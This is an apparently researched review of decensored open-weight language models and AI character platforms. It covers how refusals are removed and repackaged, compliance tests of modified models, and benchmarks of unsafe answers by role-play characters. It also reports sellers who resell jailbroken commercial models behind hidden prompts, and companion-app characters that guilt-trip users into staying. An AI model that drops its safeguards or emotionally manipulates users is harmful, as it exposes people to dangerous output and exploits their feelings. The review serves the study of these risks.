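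Many originals are inconveniently large for a home computer, so repackagers compress them and save them in a format that home software can read. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Repackagers don't need to know how to remove refusals, and they are mostly different people from the producers. At least 1,011 accounts published compressed copies, and only 24% of producers did so.

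Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest made 36%, using a partly automated process, and takes requests from the public. The third-largest describes itself as part of the same team, so the three accounts may be two operations. It has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and decensored ones are a small part of its output. Some of the people who spread decensored models therefore seem to have no special interest in decensoring.

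The user then needs a program that runs models locally. Some of these programs have their own catalogue, from which the user can download a model by name. Of the uploads that 10a Labs identified, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights, the range that runs most easily on laptops and home graphics cards.

The last step is an application, which adds features such as a chat window, a set of characters or document search. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to a decensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of these, cybersecurity tools 16% and document processing 16%. Another 76 applications were for sexual role-play and 16 for sexual storytelling, together 5.6% of the total.

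Those 92 projects were mostly tiny, averaging 3.7 stars each (a star is roughly a bookmark by another GitHub user). One project had 81 of the total of about 340. But 5.6% is a poor guide to how many people use decensored models for role-play. A general chatbot can also play a kidnapper, and the search would probably have missed a role-play program that works with any model and doesn't mention decensored ones.

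### How 10a Labs found and sorted the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything uploaded by 15 prolific producers. This gave 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 labelled each one as an original, a compressed copy, a merger of several models, a harmful dataset or a false match. It rejected 30.3% as false matches. The remaining 12,360 were originals and compressed copies, except for 547 mergers and 178 datasets. A similar search of GitHub produced 44,705 candidates, of which 1,643 counted as applications.

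Nobody checked a sample of the labels by hand, so the error rate is unknown. This matters more for the applications than for the models, because only about one in 27 GitHub candidates was counted. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of the irrelevant ones, about 430 of the 1,643 applications would be mistakes. At the same error rate, only about 54 of the more than 12,000 Hugging Face models would be mistakes.

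The study also covers only two platforms and leaves out private projects, Chinese hosting sites and files that people pass on directly. GitHub shows at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese searches, so the study probably undercounts applications in those languages.

### Why a deleted model may still be available

According to 10a Labs, repackaging makes decensored models hard to remove. If a producer's page disappears, the compressed copies remain under other accounts and sometimes on other sites.

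The number of copies varies widely around the average of 2.4, though. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged 1.9. Some originals presumably have no copies, and those would no longer be publicly available if the producer's page were removed.

10a Labs measured how often models were copied, not whether they stayed available. The second-largest repackager, which had made 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection. 10a Labs says these models persist as copies elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many of the 936 it could still find. That number would have been much better evidence of survival than the average.

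In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face that lacked adequate safeguards, then looked for them on five other hosting platforms. They found 3,826 of them (33%), all copied directly from Hugging Face and nearly all on two of the platforms. Some platforms may also delete a model when Hugging Face does, but the researchers didn't test this.

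No site can delete the copies on people's computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with hosted models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When an update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It has no comparable way to recall the open-weight model it released later that year, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

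The long supply chain has a disadvantage for users too. Casper and colleagues note that it gives more people a chance to add harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors, and makes it harder to work out who is responsible. Someone who downloads a compressed copy has to trust the original developer, the producer and the repackager, and may know only the usernames of the last two.

### What automation changed

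Removing refusals required some knowledge of how a language model works internally until November 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work. The output of original decensored models rose from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. Roughly 44% of all the originals came from that later period, which was about a sixth of the study period.

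The number of producers also grew, from about 640 to more than 1,055, and the new tool's users were more likely to keep publishing models. About 49% of them had published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of producers who used further training.

It's less clear how much of the increase was due to the tool, which accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share applies to the whole period after its release, people were making about 180 models a month with the tool and 155 without it. The 155 is still far more than the earlier average of 89, possibly because other methods also became more popular. But 10a Labs couldn't identify the tool behind 38% of the originals, so some of the 155 may have been made with the new tool. The 89 is also an average over nearly two years, so monthly output may already have been higher by October 2025.

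Applications followed a different timetable. Programmers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before the new tool came out, so the tool can't have started the acceleration.

10a Labs thinks the cause was easier installation, since the acceleration coincided with the development of one local program's catalogue. The descriptions of the applications partly support this. About 43% of the 1,643 mentioned that program, while 14% mentioned downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. One family of decensored models, which the catalogue offers by default, was used in 30% of the applications.

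The timing rules out one cause but doesn't establish the other. Open-weight models were also improving in 2025, and AI coding tools were making it quicker to write any small application. 10a Labs doesn't report a comparison with applications built on ordinary open-weight models over the same months. If the number of those applications grew just as fast, there would be little reason to look for a cause specific to decensored models.

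The growth may also look steeper than it was, because the search could only find projects that still existed. If programmers had deleted many of their abandoned projects from 2024, the counts for the early months would be too low. The data end about four months after the new tool appeared, probably too soon to tell whether the extra models will lead to more applications.

The user writing the thriller needs only one model that writes well and runs on their computer, so a fourfold increase in models doesn't make them four times as accessible. Automation probably helps the user more by shortening the wait for a decensored version of each new model. The developer of one removal tool said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

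### Why the totals differ

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models in July 2025, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 8,608 two months later. The second count is about a quarter lower because the studies counted different things, not because decensored models became that much less common. The later study by 10a Labs counted something different again.

Lin and colleagues included any model without adequate safeguards, whether or not anyone had removed them. They began with 1,218 models labelled as uncensored and the same number labelled as safety-trained. They linked 17,104 candidates in a network that showed which models and datasets each one came from, and trained a classifier to judge models partly by those links. A model fine-tuned from an uncensored model on toxic data is probably uncensored even if it isn't described that way. The researchers ran 84 of the models the classifier had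 picked out and judged all of them uncensored.

This broad definition includes base models, which have had no post-training and so have no refusals to remove. The oldest models in the count date from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* used "roleplay" as a search term, so its total probably includes models trained to play characters better, with no attempt to change their refusals. 10a Labs counted only models whose makers had deliberately weakened the safety training, and copies and merges of those models.

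| Study | Data collected up to | Models | What counts | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Any model without adequate safeguards, including base models | 8,647 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | 8,608 | Any text model that matches the keywords | At least 4,609 in a format for home computers |
| 10a Labs | March 2026, for uploads since January 2024 | 12,182 | Deliberately altered models, with their copies and mergers | 8,164 |

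Copies make up much of the total in each study. Without the compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' count falls to about 2,950 and 10a Labs' to about 4,020. Even these figures probably overstate the variety, because 10a Labs counted uploads rather than distinct sets of weights. If two producers make much the same change to the same model, each upload counts separately.

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that in May Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models with any of three labels, and that it has removed some such models but not others. Both figures depend on how uploaders label their models.

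The developer who altered Gemma 4 also told the Financial Times, The Irish Times' source, that people had made more than 3,500 models with his tool by May 2026. 10a Labs' figures imply that the tool behind the late-2025 surge had produced only about 800 original models by early March. If the two are the same tool, either production rose very sharply in the spring or the developer was also counting compressed copies. The second seems more likely.

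### Why downloads are not users

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads, though download counts were unavailable for about a tenth of the models. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. Their broader definition explains much of the gap. Mistral or the research group EleutherAI had themselves published seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list, and these seven had about 73 million downloads in total.

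Neither total measures how many people use decensored models. Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of separate users, and the same person may download a model again for a new computer. Rented servers can inflate the count more, because some download the model each time they start, so one developer whose server restarts daily could add 365 downloads in a year. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all the models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* combined, but it's unlikely that 38 million people had installed it.

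Download counts can also understate use. A website may download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. Files that people get from a local program's catalogue or another hosting site don't appear in Hugging Face's figures.

Compressed copies of models are made for home computers, but they receive a small share of downloads, which suggests that most downloads come from developers, researchers and servers rather than people at home. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 47.5% of the models were labelled as compressed, but these received only 10.1% of the downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found a similarly low share, about 4%, for compressed models across Hugging Face as a whole.

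The 10.1% is probably too low, however. The largest repackager in 10a Labs' study also appears in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, where it alone received 21.5% of the downloads. Since that account specialises in compressed copies, many of its copies must have lacked the label. Home users could therefore account for a much larger share of downloads than the labels suggest, but that share is unknown.

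Download figures are more useful for showing where people look. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and 20 accounts received 85.8%. Lin and colleagues found that only about 8% of the models on their list had more than 10,000 downloads. Most decensored models get little attention, and a newcomer who follows the download counts will end up with a model from one of a few accounts.

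After that, nobody can track the models, because they run on people's own computers. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many people run a decensored model at home.

### Services that need no installation

Many people use a website or app that runs a model for them instead of downloading one. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored text. They identified the models behind 65 of these websites, and 52 of those used at least one open-weight model from the researchers' list.

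Of the 52, 37 offered sexual role-play and eight offered sexual storytelling, with some offering both. Such projects were much rarer on GitHub, where they made up 5.6% of 10a Labs' applications and 14 of the 229 that Lin and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from the way they searched, since two of the seven directories list only adult chatbots. Role-players may also prefer a finished website because they just want to talk to a character, while programmers might enjoy setting up a model.

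About seven in ten of the websites charged for access, through subscriptions or credits that customers use up as they chat. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It had also renamed its two decensored models, so customers couldn't easily tell that these were freely available elsewhere. Because 71% of the websites also offered closed or safety-trained models, someone using an "uncensored" service isn't necessarily using a decensored model.

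Developers can also pay a service for access to the models it hosts and build their own products with them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one decensored model among 529 on a major service in October 2025, and concluded that cloud hosting of such models was rare. That may be true of the large marketplaces, but the websites that Lin and colleagues found can run models on their own servers without listing them anywhere.

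Commercial services and hobbyists supply each other with decensored models. For example, 10a Labs describes a company that sells both mainstream and decensored models and commissioned a decensored one from a well-known hobbyist producer. The usual repackagers then made 73 copies of that model for people to run at home.

The same company charges $0.50 for every million tokens that its role-play model reads. With 20,000 tokens of story in the context, each turn costs about one cent, so a hundred turns would cost about a dollar, plus a charge for the text the model writes. At that price, the cost of hardware is no longer a barrier for most people in rich countries. Some applications also let people use a model without visiting a separate website. Of the applications on GitHub, 110 mentioned the messaging app Telegram, where users can talk to a model as they would to any other contact.

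Some sellers advertise openly. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports that a start-up launched a decensored version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at the end of August, about a month after the original came out. The start-up is aimed at developers who find mainstream models too cautious, but it still blocks some material, including text about self-harm. One critic warned that it would create a grey market for companies looking for jailbroken models.

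Other services sell through criminal forums. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes one that costs $35 to $75 a month on the forum and $22 to about $47 on its own website. The seller claims to have built a model with 120 billion weights. The security company Sophos couldn't confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

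Sophos adds that many supposedly original models are probably altered open-weight ones, or existing models with special instructions. In the second case, the customer may be paying for a jailbroken commercial model. The seller opens an account with the provider, adds a jailbreak prompt to every conversation and charges customers for access. Customers don't have to find the prompt or even know it exists. This resembles the websites of 2023 that packaged a prompt with a model, except that the seller hides the arrangement.

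Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 212 malicious AI services that found both jailbreak prompts and decensored models in use. There don't seem to be any recent figures on how many services resell jailbroken access.

A provider can stop resold access for every customer at once by blocking the jailbreak prompt or closing the seller's account, so Sophos expects services with decensored models to last longer. But their customers don't have a copy of the model either, and the seller can replace it, raise the price or shut down. Someone writing the thriller on such a site could lose the kidnapper overnight, along with any unsaved parts of the story.

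## How do decensored and role-play models behave?

Decensored models comply with most requests that ordinary models refuse, but few comply with everything. It's much less clear whether they write better fiction, because most tests measure only whether the model answers a single question.

### How often decensored models still refuse

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The 20 modified models are a small sample of the 3,471 original decensored models counted in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, but they came from several model families and could all run on high-end home computers.

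Each model answered 50 prompts once. Another language model drafted the prompts and Sokhansanj revised them, avoiding the standard lists of forbidden requests because the people who decensor models may have used those lists in training. The subjects included fraud, violence, discrimination and misinformation. Nearly half the prompts concerned Chinese regulations, and some of these asked for political statements that are lawful in many other countries, so not every "unsafe" request in this test is dangerous.

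GPT-5 judged the answers, and both partial and full answers counted as compliance. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand, and GPT-5's judgments of whether the model had complied matched those labels in 99.7% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the five judges considered, matched them in 68.3%.

The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published a month earlier, gave 74.1% and 18.8% for the same 25 models. It used a different judge, which probably explains most of the change. The journal published a two-page notice about the paper in January 2026, so the October 2025 figures may not be final.

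The two averages describe separate groups of models, so they don't show what happened to a given model when someone removed its refusals. The preprint's results for individual models do include three direct comparisons, each between an original and a modified version of it:

| Original model | Weights | Original complied | Modified version complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 4% | 67% |
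| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 12% | 82% |
| DeepSeek's R1, in a smaller version based on Qwen | 14 billion | 41% | 59% |

The DeepSeek model gained only 18 percentage points, partly because it refused so little before it was modified. Its high compliance before modification also raises the average for the unmodified group. In the journal version, the other four unmodified models complied with about 14% of requests.

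In the preprint, the most compliant modified model answered 96% of the requests and the least compliant answered 35%, fewer than the unmodified DeepSeek model. Chance can't explain a 61-point gap, but small differences in rank mean little because the test used only 50 prompts. With that few, a model that scores 80% could easily have a true rate 10 points higher or lower.

Size doesn't seem to explain it either. In the preprint, modified models with up to 24 billion weights averaged 79%, those with 30 to 34 billion averaged 77%, and those with 37 billion or more averaged 62%. But two of the five largest were based on Meta's Llama, and the three modified Llama models had the lowest scores of all the modified models (35%, 47% and 57%). Without those two, the largest models averaged 73%. The paper's abstract says that some models with 14 billion weights matched or exceeded models with 70 billion,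 but only one of the modified models had 70 billion.

A model that often refuses requests can become very compliant once it is decensored. The unmodified Qwen models refused more than any others, yet decensored Qwen models were among the most compliant. Only one compressed model ranked near the top for compliance, and it came second, so compression didn't bring refusals back in that case.

Compliance also varied by subject. The unmodified models complied with almost no harmful instructions, while the modified ones complied with more than 75%. Compliance increased least for requests for discriminatory content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who decensor models may not prioritize such content, in which case a model could write a murder scene but still refuse to write a bigot's dialogue.

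Excluding nonsense and technical errors, about 17% of the modified models' answers were refusals. If each dark scene in a story independently had that chance of being refused, a model would write all the scenes in about 40% of stories with five such scenes. Allowing a second attempt at each scene would raise that to 87%. The real figures for fiction could be much higher, since most of the prompts asked for material to use in the real world and none set up a role-play. The test measured only single answers, so it can't show whether refusals become more or less common as a story goes on.

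### What characters say on role-play platforms

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) tested 16 popular character platforms, including Character.AI, but excluded apps built around a single long-term companion.

On each platform, the researchers took the 100 most popular characters and 100 others at random. They divided 5,000 questions into lists of 50 and gave one list to each popular character, then shuffled the questions and did the same with the random characters, so each group answered the full set once. The questions covered 16 kinds of unsafe content, from toxic language to financial fraud, and came from the harder part of an existing benchmark. The results show how characters respond to difficult questions, but provide little evidence of how often unsafe content comes up in an ordinary chat.

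A classifier rated each answer from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or higher counted as unsafe. Adult content didn't count against characters whose platform allowed it. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The platforms ranged from just under 39% to about 80%, while every general-purpose model was below 25%.

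The gap was especially large for unfair treatment of social groups and for false beliefs. The general-purpose models almost never gave unsafe answers on these subjects, but the typical platform did so about 60% of the time. Even characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content failed 46% of the questions about it.

Asking each question twice probably raised the platforms' rate. The researchers put each question to a character twice in a row and judged the two answers together, because some platforms cut answers short and some characters open with a fixed reply whatever the user writes. This gave a character two chances to produce something unsafe. If the two answers were independent, a 41% chance of an unsafe answer each time would produce a combined rate of 65%. Answers in the same chat are unlikely to be independent, and the second often just continued the first, so the true effect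 should be smaller. Even 41% would be more than twice the rate for general-purpose models.

The classifier agreed with human labels on only 85.2% of a sample of 500 answers, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 19% of the safe ones. If it did this equally often with the general-purpose models, it could have reported 17.7% for them even if every answer had been safe. So those models may be safer than reported. The classifier may also be more likely to flag a safe answer when a character delivers it in a menacing voice, which would exaggerate the gap.

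Platform characters rarely used standard refusal phrases, and refusals made up a smaller share of their safe answers than of general-purpose models' safe answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the platforms may lack refusal mechanisms. But they detected refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases, which would probably miss refusals made in character, such as a kidnapper telling a detective to stop asking questions.

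### Which characters gave more unsafe answers

To compare characters across platforms, the researchers subtracted each platform's overall rate of unsafe answers from the character's own rate. A character that answered 75% of its questions unsafely on a platform with an overall rate of 65% would score +10 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the characters' traits from their descriptions, tags and opening scenes, and the researchers agreed with 96 of the 100 results they checked.

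| Feature | Higher rate of unsafe answers | Lower rate of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Cruel: about +13 points | Humble: about −10 points |
| Relationship to the user | Enemy: +8.2 | Friend: −4.2 |
| Feelings about the user | Dislikes the user: +5.0 | Likes the user: −1.9 |
| Past suffering | Not a victim: +1.5 | Victim: −3.0 |

Characters whose occupation was villain or member of a criminal group were more than 15 points above their platforms' averages. These figures overlap and can't be added together, because a villain is often also cruel and hostile to the user. The physical setting made almost no difference.

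Some of this is good characterisation, and Wei and colleagues say that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth. A cruel character should be unpleasant, but it's more worrying if the character also gives usable advice on committing fraud. The overall scores don't distinguish unpleasantness from usable advice.

The researchers then used the traits, together with popularity and adult status, to predict which characters were least safe. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.81. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged characters that really are in the unsafe group, with recall (R), the share of the unsafe group that the classifier finds:

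F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall were both 81%, F1 would be 0.81. The test included only characters whose rate was either below the mean or more than one standard deviation above it. If the rates followed a bell curve, that would leave out about a third of all characters, including most of the borderline ones. The classifier would probably do worse if a platform used it on every character.

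It was also less accurate at predicting particular kinds of unsafe content. For nine of the 16 kinds, the best F1 score was below 0.67. One likely reason is that each character answered only 50 questions, or about three of each kind, so there was little data to predict from.

Popular characters gave unsafe answers more often than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. This could be because users prefer less restrained characters, which would give platforms a commercial reason not to restrain them. It could also be because popular characters are more often adult ones. On every platform with both adult and non-adult characters, the adult ones gave unsafe answers more often, even though adult content itself wasn't counted as unsafe.

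### Why the platform results have no single explanation

A character's answer depends on the platform's model, its hidden instructions, the character's description and any filter. Wei and colleagues could see only the answer. They tested the general-purpose models without characters, so the gap between 65.1% and 17.7% combines the effects of everything that differed.

Suppose one platform runs a decensored model behind a strict filter, and another runs an ordinary model with no filter and thousands of villain characters. Both could have a rate of 65%. Retraining the model might help the first platform a lot, while the second might benefit more from checking its character descriptions.

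To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask the same questions of two models, with and without a character and with the filter on and off, for a total of eight combinations. They can run an open-weight model with and without a character themselves, but they would need a platform's cooperation to turn off its filter.

Experiments by Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that character descriptions alone can have a large effect, since persona prompts sharply raised the share of harmful answers. But those prompts were written as jailbreaks, and most character cards aren't. The effect would presumably be smaller on a platform with ordinary cards, unless the platform had also changed the model.

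Comparing characters on the same platform removes some of these differences, but not necessarily all. Some platforms let users choose between models, and a platform could use a separate model for adult characters. Someone who writes a villain may also be more likely to include text meant to prevent refusals. The table of traits is therefore useful for finding characters that need checking, but it doesn't show that making a character humble would make it safer.

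The researchers also started a new chat for every question, so their results show only how characters respond at the start of a conversation. A platform with a low rate might become much less safe after forty turns, or it might not change.

### Do fewer refusals make a better storyteller?

Removing refusals keeps the model from stopping when the thriller writer's story reaches the cellar. It also removes the need for a long jailbreak prompt, which Souly and colleagues found can make answers worse. But it doesn't teach the model anything about suspense or dialogue.

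Modifying a model can also damage its output. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense, such as a single word repeated many times, and another 0.6% were technical errors. The unmodified models produced neither. If each turn of a story had an independent 2.6% chance of nonsense, about 27% of 50-turn stories would contain none.

That is probably too pessimistic for a well-chosen model. The 2.6% is about 26 answers out of 1,000, and one or two badly damaged models could have produced most of them. A user can also regenerate a nonsensical reply, which is annoying but rarely ends the story. When the nonsense appears may matter more than how often. The preprint reports that models sometimes produced it in response to highly sensitive prompts in particular, so a damaged model could write forty good turns and then produce nonsense in the scene the user chose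 it for.

Sokhansanj concludes that removing refusals need not reduce capability. The paper cites earlier studies in which modified models lost little on general benchmarks, but its own test used only unsafe requests and didn't measure reasoning, instruction following or writing quality. General benchmarks might also miss the losses that matter most in fiction. A model can answer as many science questions correctly as before and still contradict earlier details in a story, such as a detective's broken arm.

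Removing refusals may also do little to improve the unconvincing villains that Yi and colleagues found. A decensored model playing a kidnapper might answer every question but still sound too patient and polite for the role.

A decensored model could even be worse at playing an opponent, because characters sometimes have to refuse things too. A kidnapper, for example, shouldn't unlock the door whenever the detective asks. Removing the model's own refusals could make its characters more compliant if the two kinds of refusal overlap inside the network. But the model may represent them separately, in which case its characters would still refuse as before. None of the tests described here measured this.

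### Models trained for fiction

Removing a model's refusals affects whether it will write a scene, while training it to write fiction or play characters affects how it writes one. A model can have either change without the other, so a fiction model can write excellent dialogue and still refuse some scenes, and a decensored model can agree to write those scenes but write them badly.

*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) describes two main ways to make a model play a character. One is to train it on questions and answers in that character's voice. Even a small model can learn a character's style this way, but it often does poorly with characters outside its training data. The other is to put a description of the character in the context, as a character card does. This works with any character but relies on the model's existing ability.

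In practice, decensored and role-play models overlap. According to Wei and colleagues, many character platforms fine-tune an existing model both to stay in character and to be less restricted. They also cite research in which fine-tuning for one purpose weakened safety in unrelated areas. A developer who only wanted better dialogue could therefore end up with a model that refuses less. A user who likes that model's stories may credit the missing refusals when the real cause is the fiction training.

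The survey in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* probably covered both kinds of model, but its test measured only compliance. The top-ranked model could therefore be a worse choice for the thriller than one that refused more requests overall but rarely refused fiction.

### What role-play benchmarks measure

Role-play benchmarks measure how well a model plays a character. Peng and Chen used one called CharacterEval, which contains 8,032 questions about 77 characters from Chinese fiction. The model receives a character's profile and part of a conversation, and writes the next reply. A second model, trained for the purpose, scores the reply from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency, empathy, knowledge of the character's world and fidelity to the character's behaviour.

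Famous characters can make a model look better than it is. A model given a profile of Harry Potter can also draw on its training data about him, so it might do well even if the profile is poor. To test this, Peng and Chen replaced the character's name with a placeholder, collected the replies, and put the name back before scoring them. The table shows the average scores for fidelity to the character.

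| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only GPT-4o's fall was statistically significant, and it was less than a tenth of a point. The effect was larger for behaviour alone, where GPT-4o's score fell from 2.839 to 2.607. On a second benchmark, another language model compared pairs of replies and more often chose those written with the name. The profiles still contained the names of the character's friends, so a model could sometimes have identified the character. The true advantage of a famous name may therefore be larger.

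This matters for role-play because many characters on the platforms are original. The kidnapper in the thriller exists only in the user's card and the story so far, so a model's score for Harry Potter may overstate how well it will play the kidnapper.

A better character description can improve role-play. Peng and Chen had each model take a personality test in character, then added the resulting personality type and its definition to the prompt. GPT-4o's fidelity score rose from 2.801 to 2.975, Gemini's barely changed, from 3.254 to 3.282, and Llama's fell slightly. On this measure, only GPT-4o improved substantially, although Peng and Chen call the improvement consistent. Personality types from the models' own tests helped about as much as those chosen by people on a fan website, so a user wouldn't need to look one up.

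All three were general-purpose models with their refusals in place, so these results can't show whether decensoring helps. CharacterEval includes earlier dialogue, which makes it more relevant to a continuing story than a question in a new chat. But it scores only the next reply, and the model doesn't have to continue from its own earlier mistakes. The benchmark won't detect a contradiction such as giving the kidnapper a brother in turn 12 and making him an only child in turn 60.

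Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested models in long conversations and found that they gradually fell out of character. Their study is better evidence on consistency, but it didn't compare an original model with a decensored version of it.

A direct comparison would use three versions of one model: the original, one with only its refusals removed, and one trained on fiction but with its refusals left intact. Each would play the same characters through the same long stories, which would include both mild and dark scenes. Readers would compare the results without knowing which version wrote them. If they preferred the decensored version only where the original had refused, its advantage would come from finishing the scene rather than writing it better.

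If readers truly preferred one version 60% of the time, such a study would need about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual level of statistical significance. Reading 200 long stories takes much longer than reading 200 single answers, which may be one reason tests of single answers are much more common.

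## Who uses these methods, and what harm has been recorded?

There seems to be no survey of people who use jailbreak prompts or decensored models for role-play. The best evidence of what they might want comes from ordinary character platforms, where millions of people write stories with chat models and many complain publicly when a filter interferes.

Kieserman and colleagues studied both the stories and the complaints by analysing the descriptions of 2,468 characters on Character.AI (1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 picked at random) and 2,078 posts from seven Reddit forums. They found two main uses. In intimate role-play, the user wants a romantic, flirtatious or sexual relationship with the character. In narrative exploration, the user wants to develop a plot or explore a fictional world, often one from a game or an anime series. The same character can serve both purposes.

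| What the description includes | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as obsessive jealousy | 18% | 9% |
| Danger or forced proximity | 10% | 10% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| A character from existing fiction | 39% | 57% |

One in ten descriptions on this platform put someone, usually the user, in danger or trapped them with another character, and some of those stories involve a kidnapping. Kieserman and colleagues point out that unequal power is also a familiar theme in published romance fiction, and that the violent descriptions weren't overly graphic.

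Violence was nearly twice as common among the popular characters as among the random ones. Users had exchanged about 29 million messages with the median popular character and about 800 with the median random one, so many people evidently enjoy violent stories. But the popular characters also differed in other ways, so violence may not be why they were popular.

### Too much sexual content, and too little

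A small group of users complained on Reddit that characters turned stories romantic or sexual without encouragement. One said a character had proposed after a single compliment. Many were only annoyed, but others were distressed, particularly when a character became coercive.

Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Character.AI had tightened its filters over the years, and users said they could cut off a reply halfway through or interrupt a scene at its climax. Some also blamed the filters for making characters duller and more passive. A few asked other users for jailbreaking advice, and some who had got explicit scenes past the filter posted them.

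A decensored model would be less likely to interrupt a love scene, but it might be just as likely to start one that the user didn't want. Both groups of users want more control over where the story goes.

Reddit posts don't reliably show how many users feel either way, since people who are happy with a platform have less reason to write about it. They do show that people can want jailbreak prompts for ordinary reasons. Kieserman and colleagues warn that if a platform restricts its characters heavily, users may move to one with fewer rules.

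### Where users go when a platform tightens its rules

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that some teenagers have already moved from Character.AI to other sites. After Character.AI introduced age restrictions in 2025, following several lawsuits, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, where developers of small companion and role-play sites were waiting for them.

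The Bureau interviewed four of these developers. One said he gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers, and that his former platform now has 100,000. The platform let users connect models of their choice, including open-weight models without safeguards. He said most conversations were romantic or sexual and that users tended to be young, but the platform collected no data on their ages. Another developer said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old.

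These accounts show that users move between services, but not how many do. Even if all 100,000 had come from Character.AI, they would be about 0.5% of its 20 million active users. Dozens of other small services may also have drawn users away, and some users presumably gave up role-play.

People who left a large platform for more freedom could also face new risks, including less privacy. One developer had built his site in three weeks and had nearly 400 users. The site described their conversations as encrypted and private, but he could read all of them, and did. He had also set up automatic emails that mentioned a user's last conversation, to bring back anyone who had been away for several days.

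Large services use emotional pressure as well. The Bureau cites research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who analysed 1,200 exchanges in which users said goodbye on the six most-downloaded companion apps. In 37.4% of the responses, the character used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty. A follow-up study found that these tactics could increase engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. They don't require a jailbreak prompt, and a model could use them without saying anything that a standard safety filter would block.

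### How skilled creators supply novices

The most detailed account of the people who make harmful characters is *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), a report from Graphika, a company that analyses online communities. Graphika searched five leading character platforms for characters active at the end of January 2025. It also took the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit forums, and read material from public Discord servers and an anonymous message board.

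They found two kinds of community. Some had existed long before chat models, including networks centred on eating disorders or self-harm and a fandom devoted to serial killers and mass murderers. Members of these communities used characters to pursue interests they already had. Other groups had formed around the technology itself, and their members worked together to get explicit role-play past the safeguards.

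Both kinds included people with very different skills. The most skilled could run a fine-tuned open-weight model at home or jailbreak a hosted one. They shared what they had learned, and novices followed their advice or used ready-made settings that platforms supplied. Communities also held competitions for new characters, took commissions and polled users for ideas. A novice could therefore get a character made to order without understanding how it worked.

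This resembles the exchange of jailbreak prompts described earlier, in which a small number of writers supply a much larger audience, but Graphika doesn't report what share of users relied on someone else's work. The communities also differed on what was acceptable. On Reddit, creators of adult characters agreed that under-18s shouldn't be on platforms with explicit material, partly because they saw under-18s as a liability, but they disagreed about the limits of sexual fiction. Contributors to the anonymous message board showed little concern about any limits.

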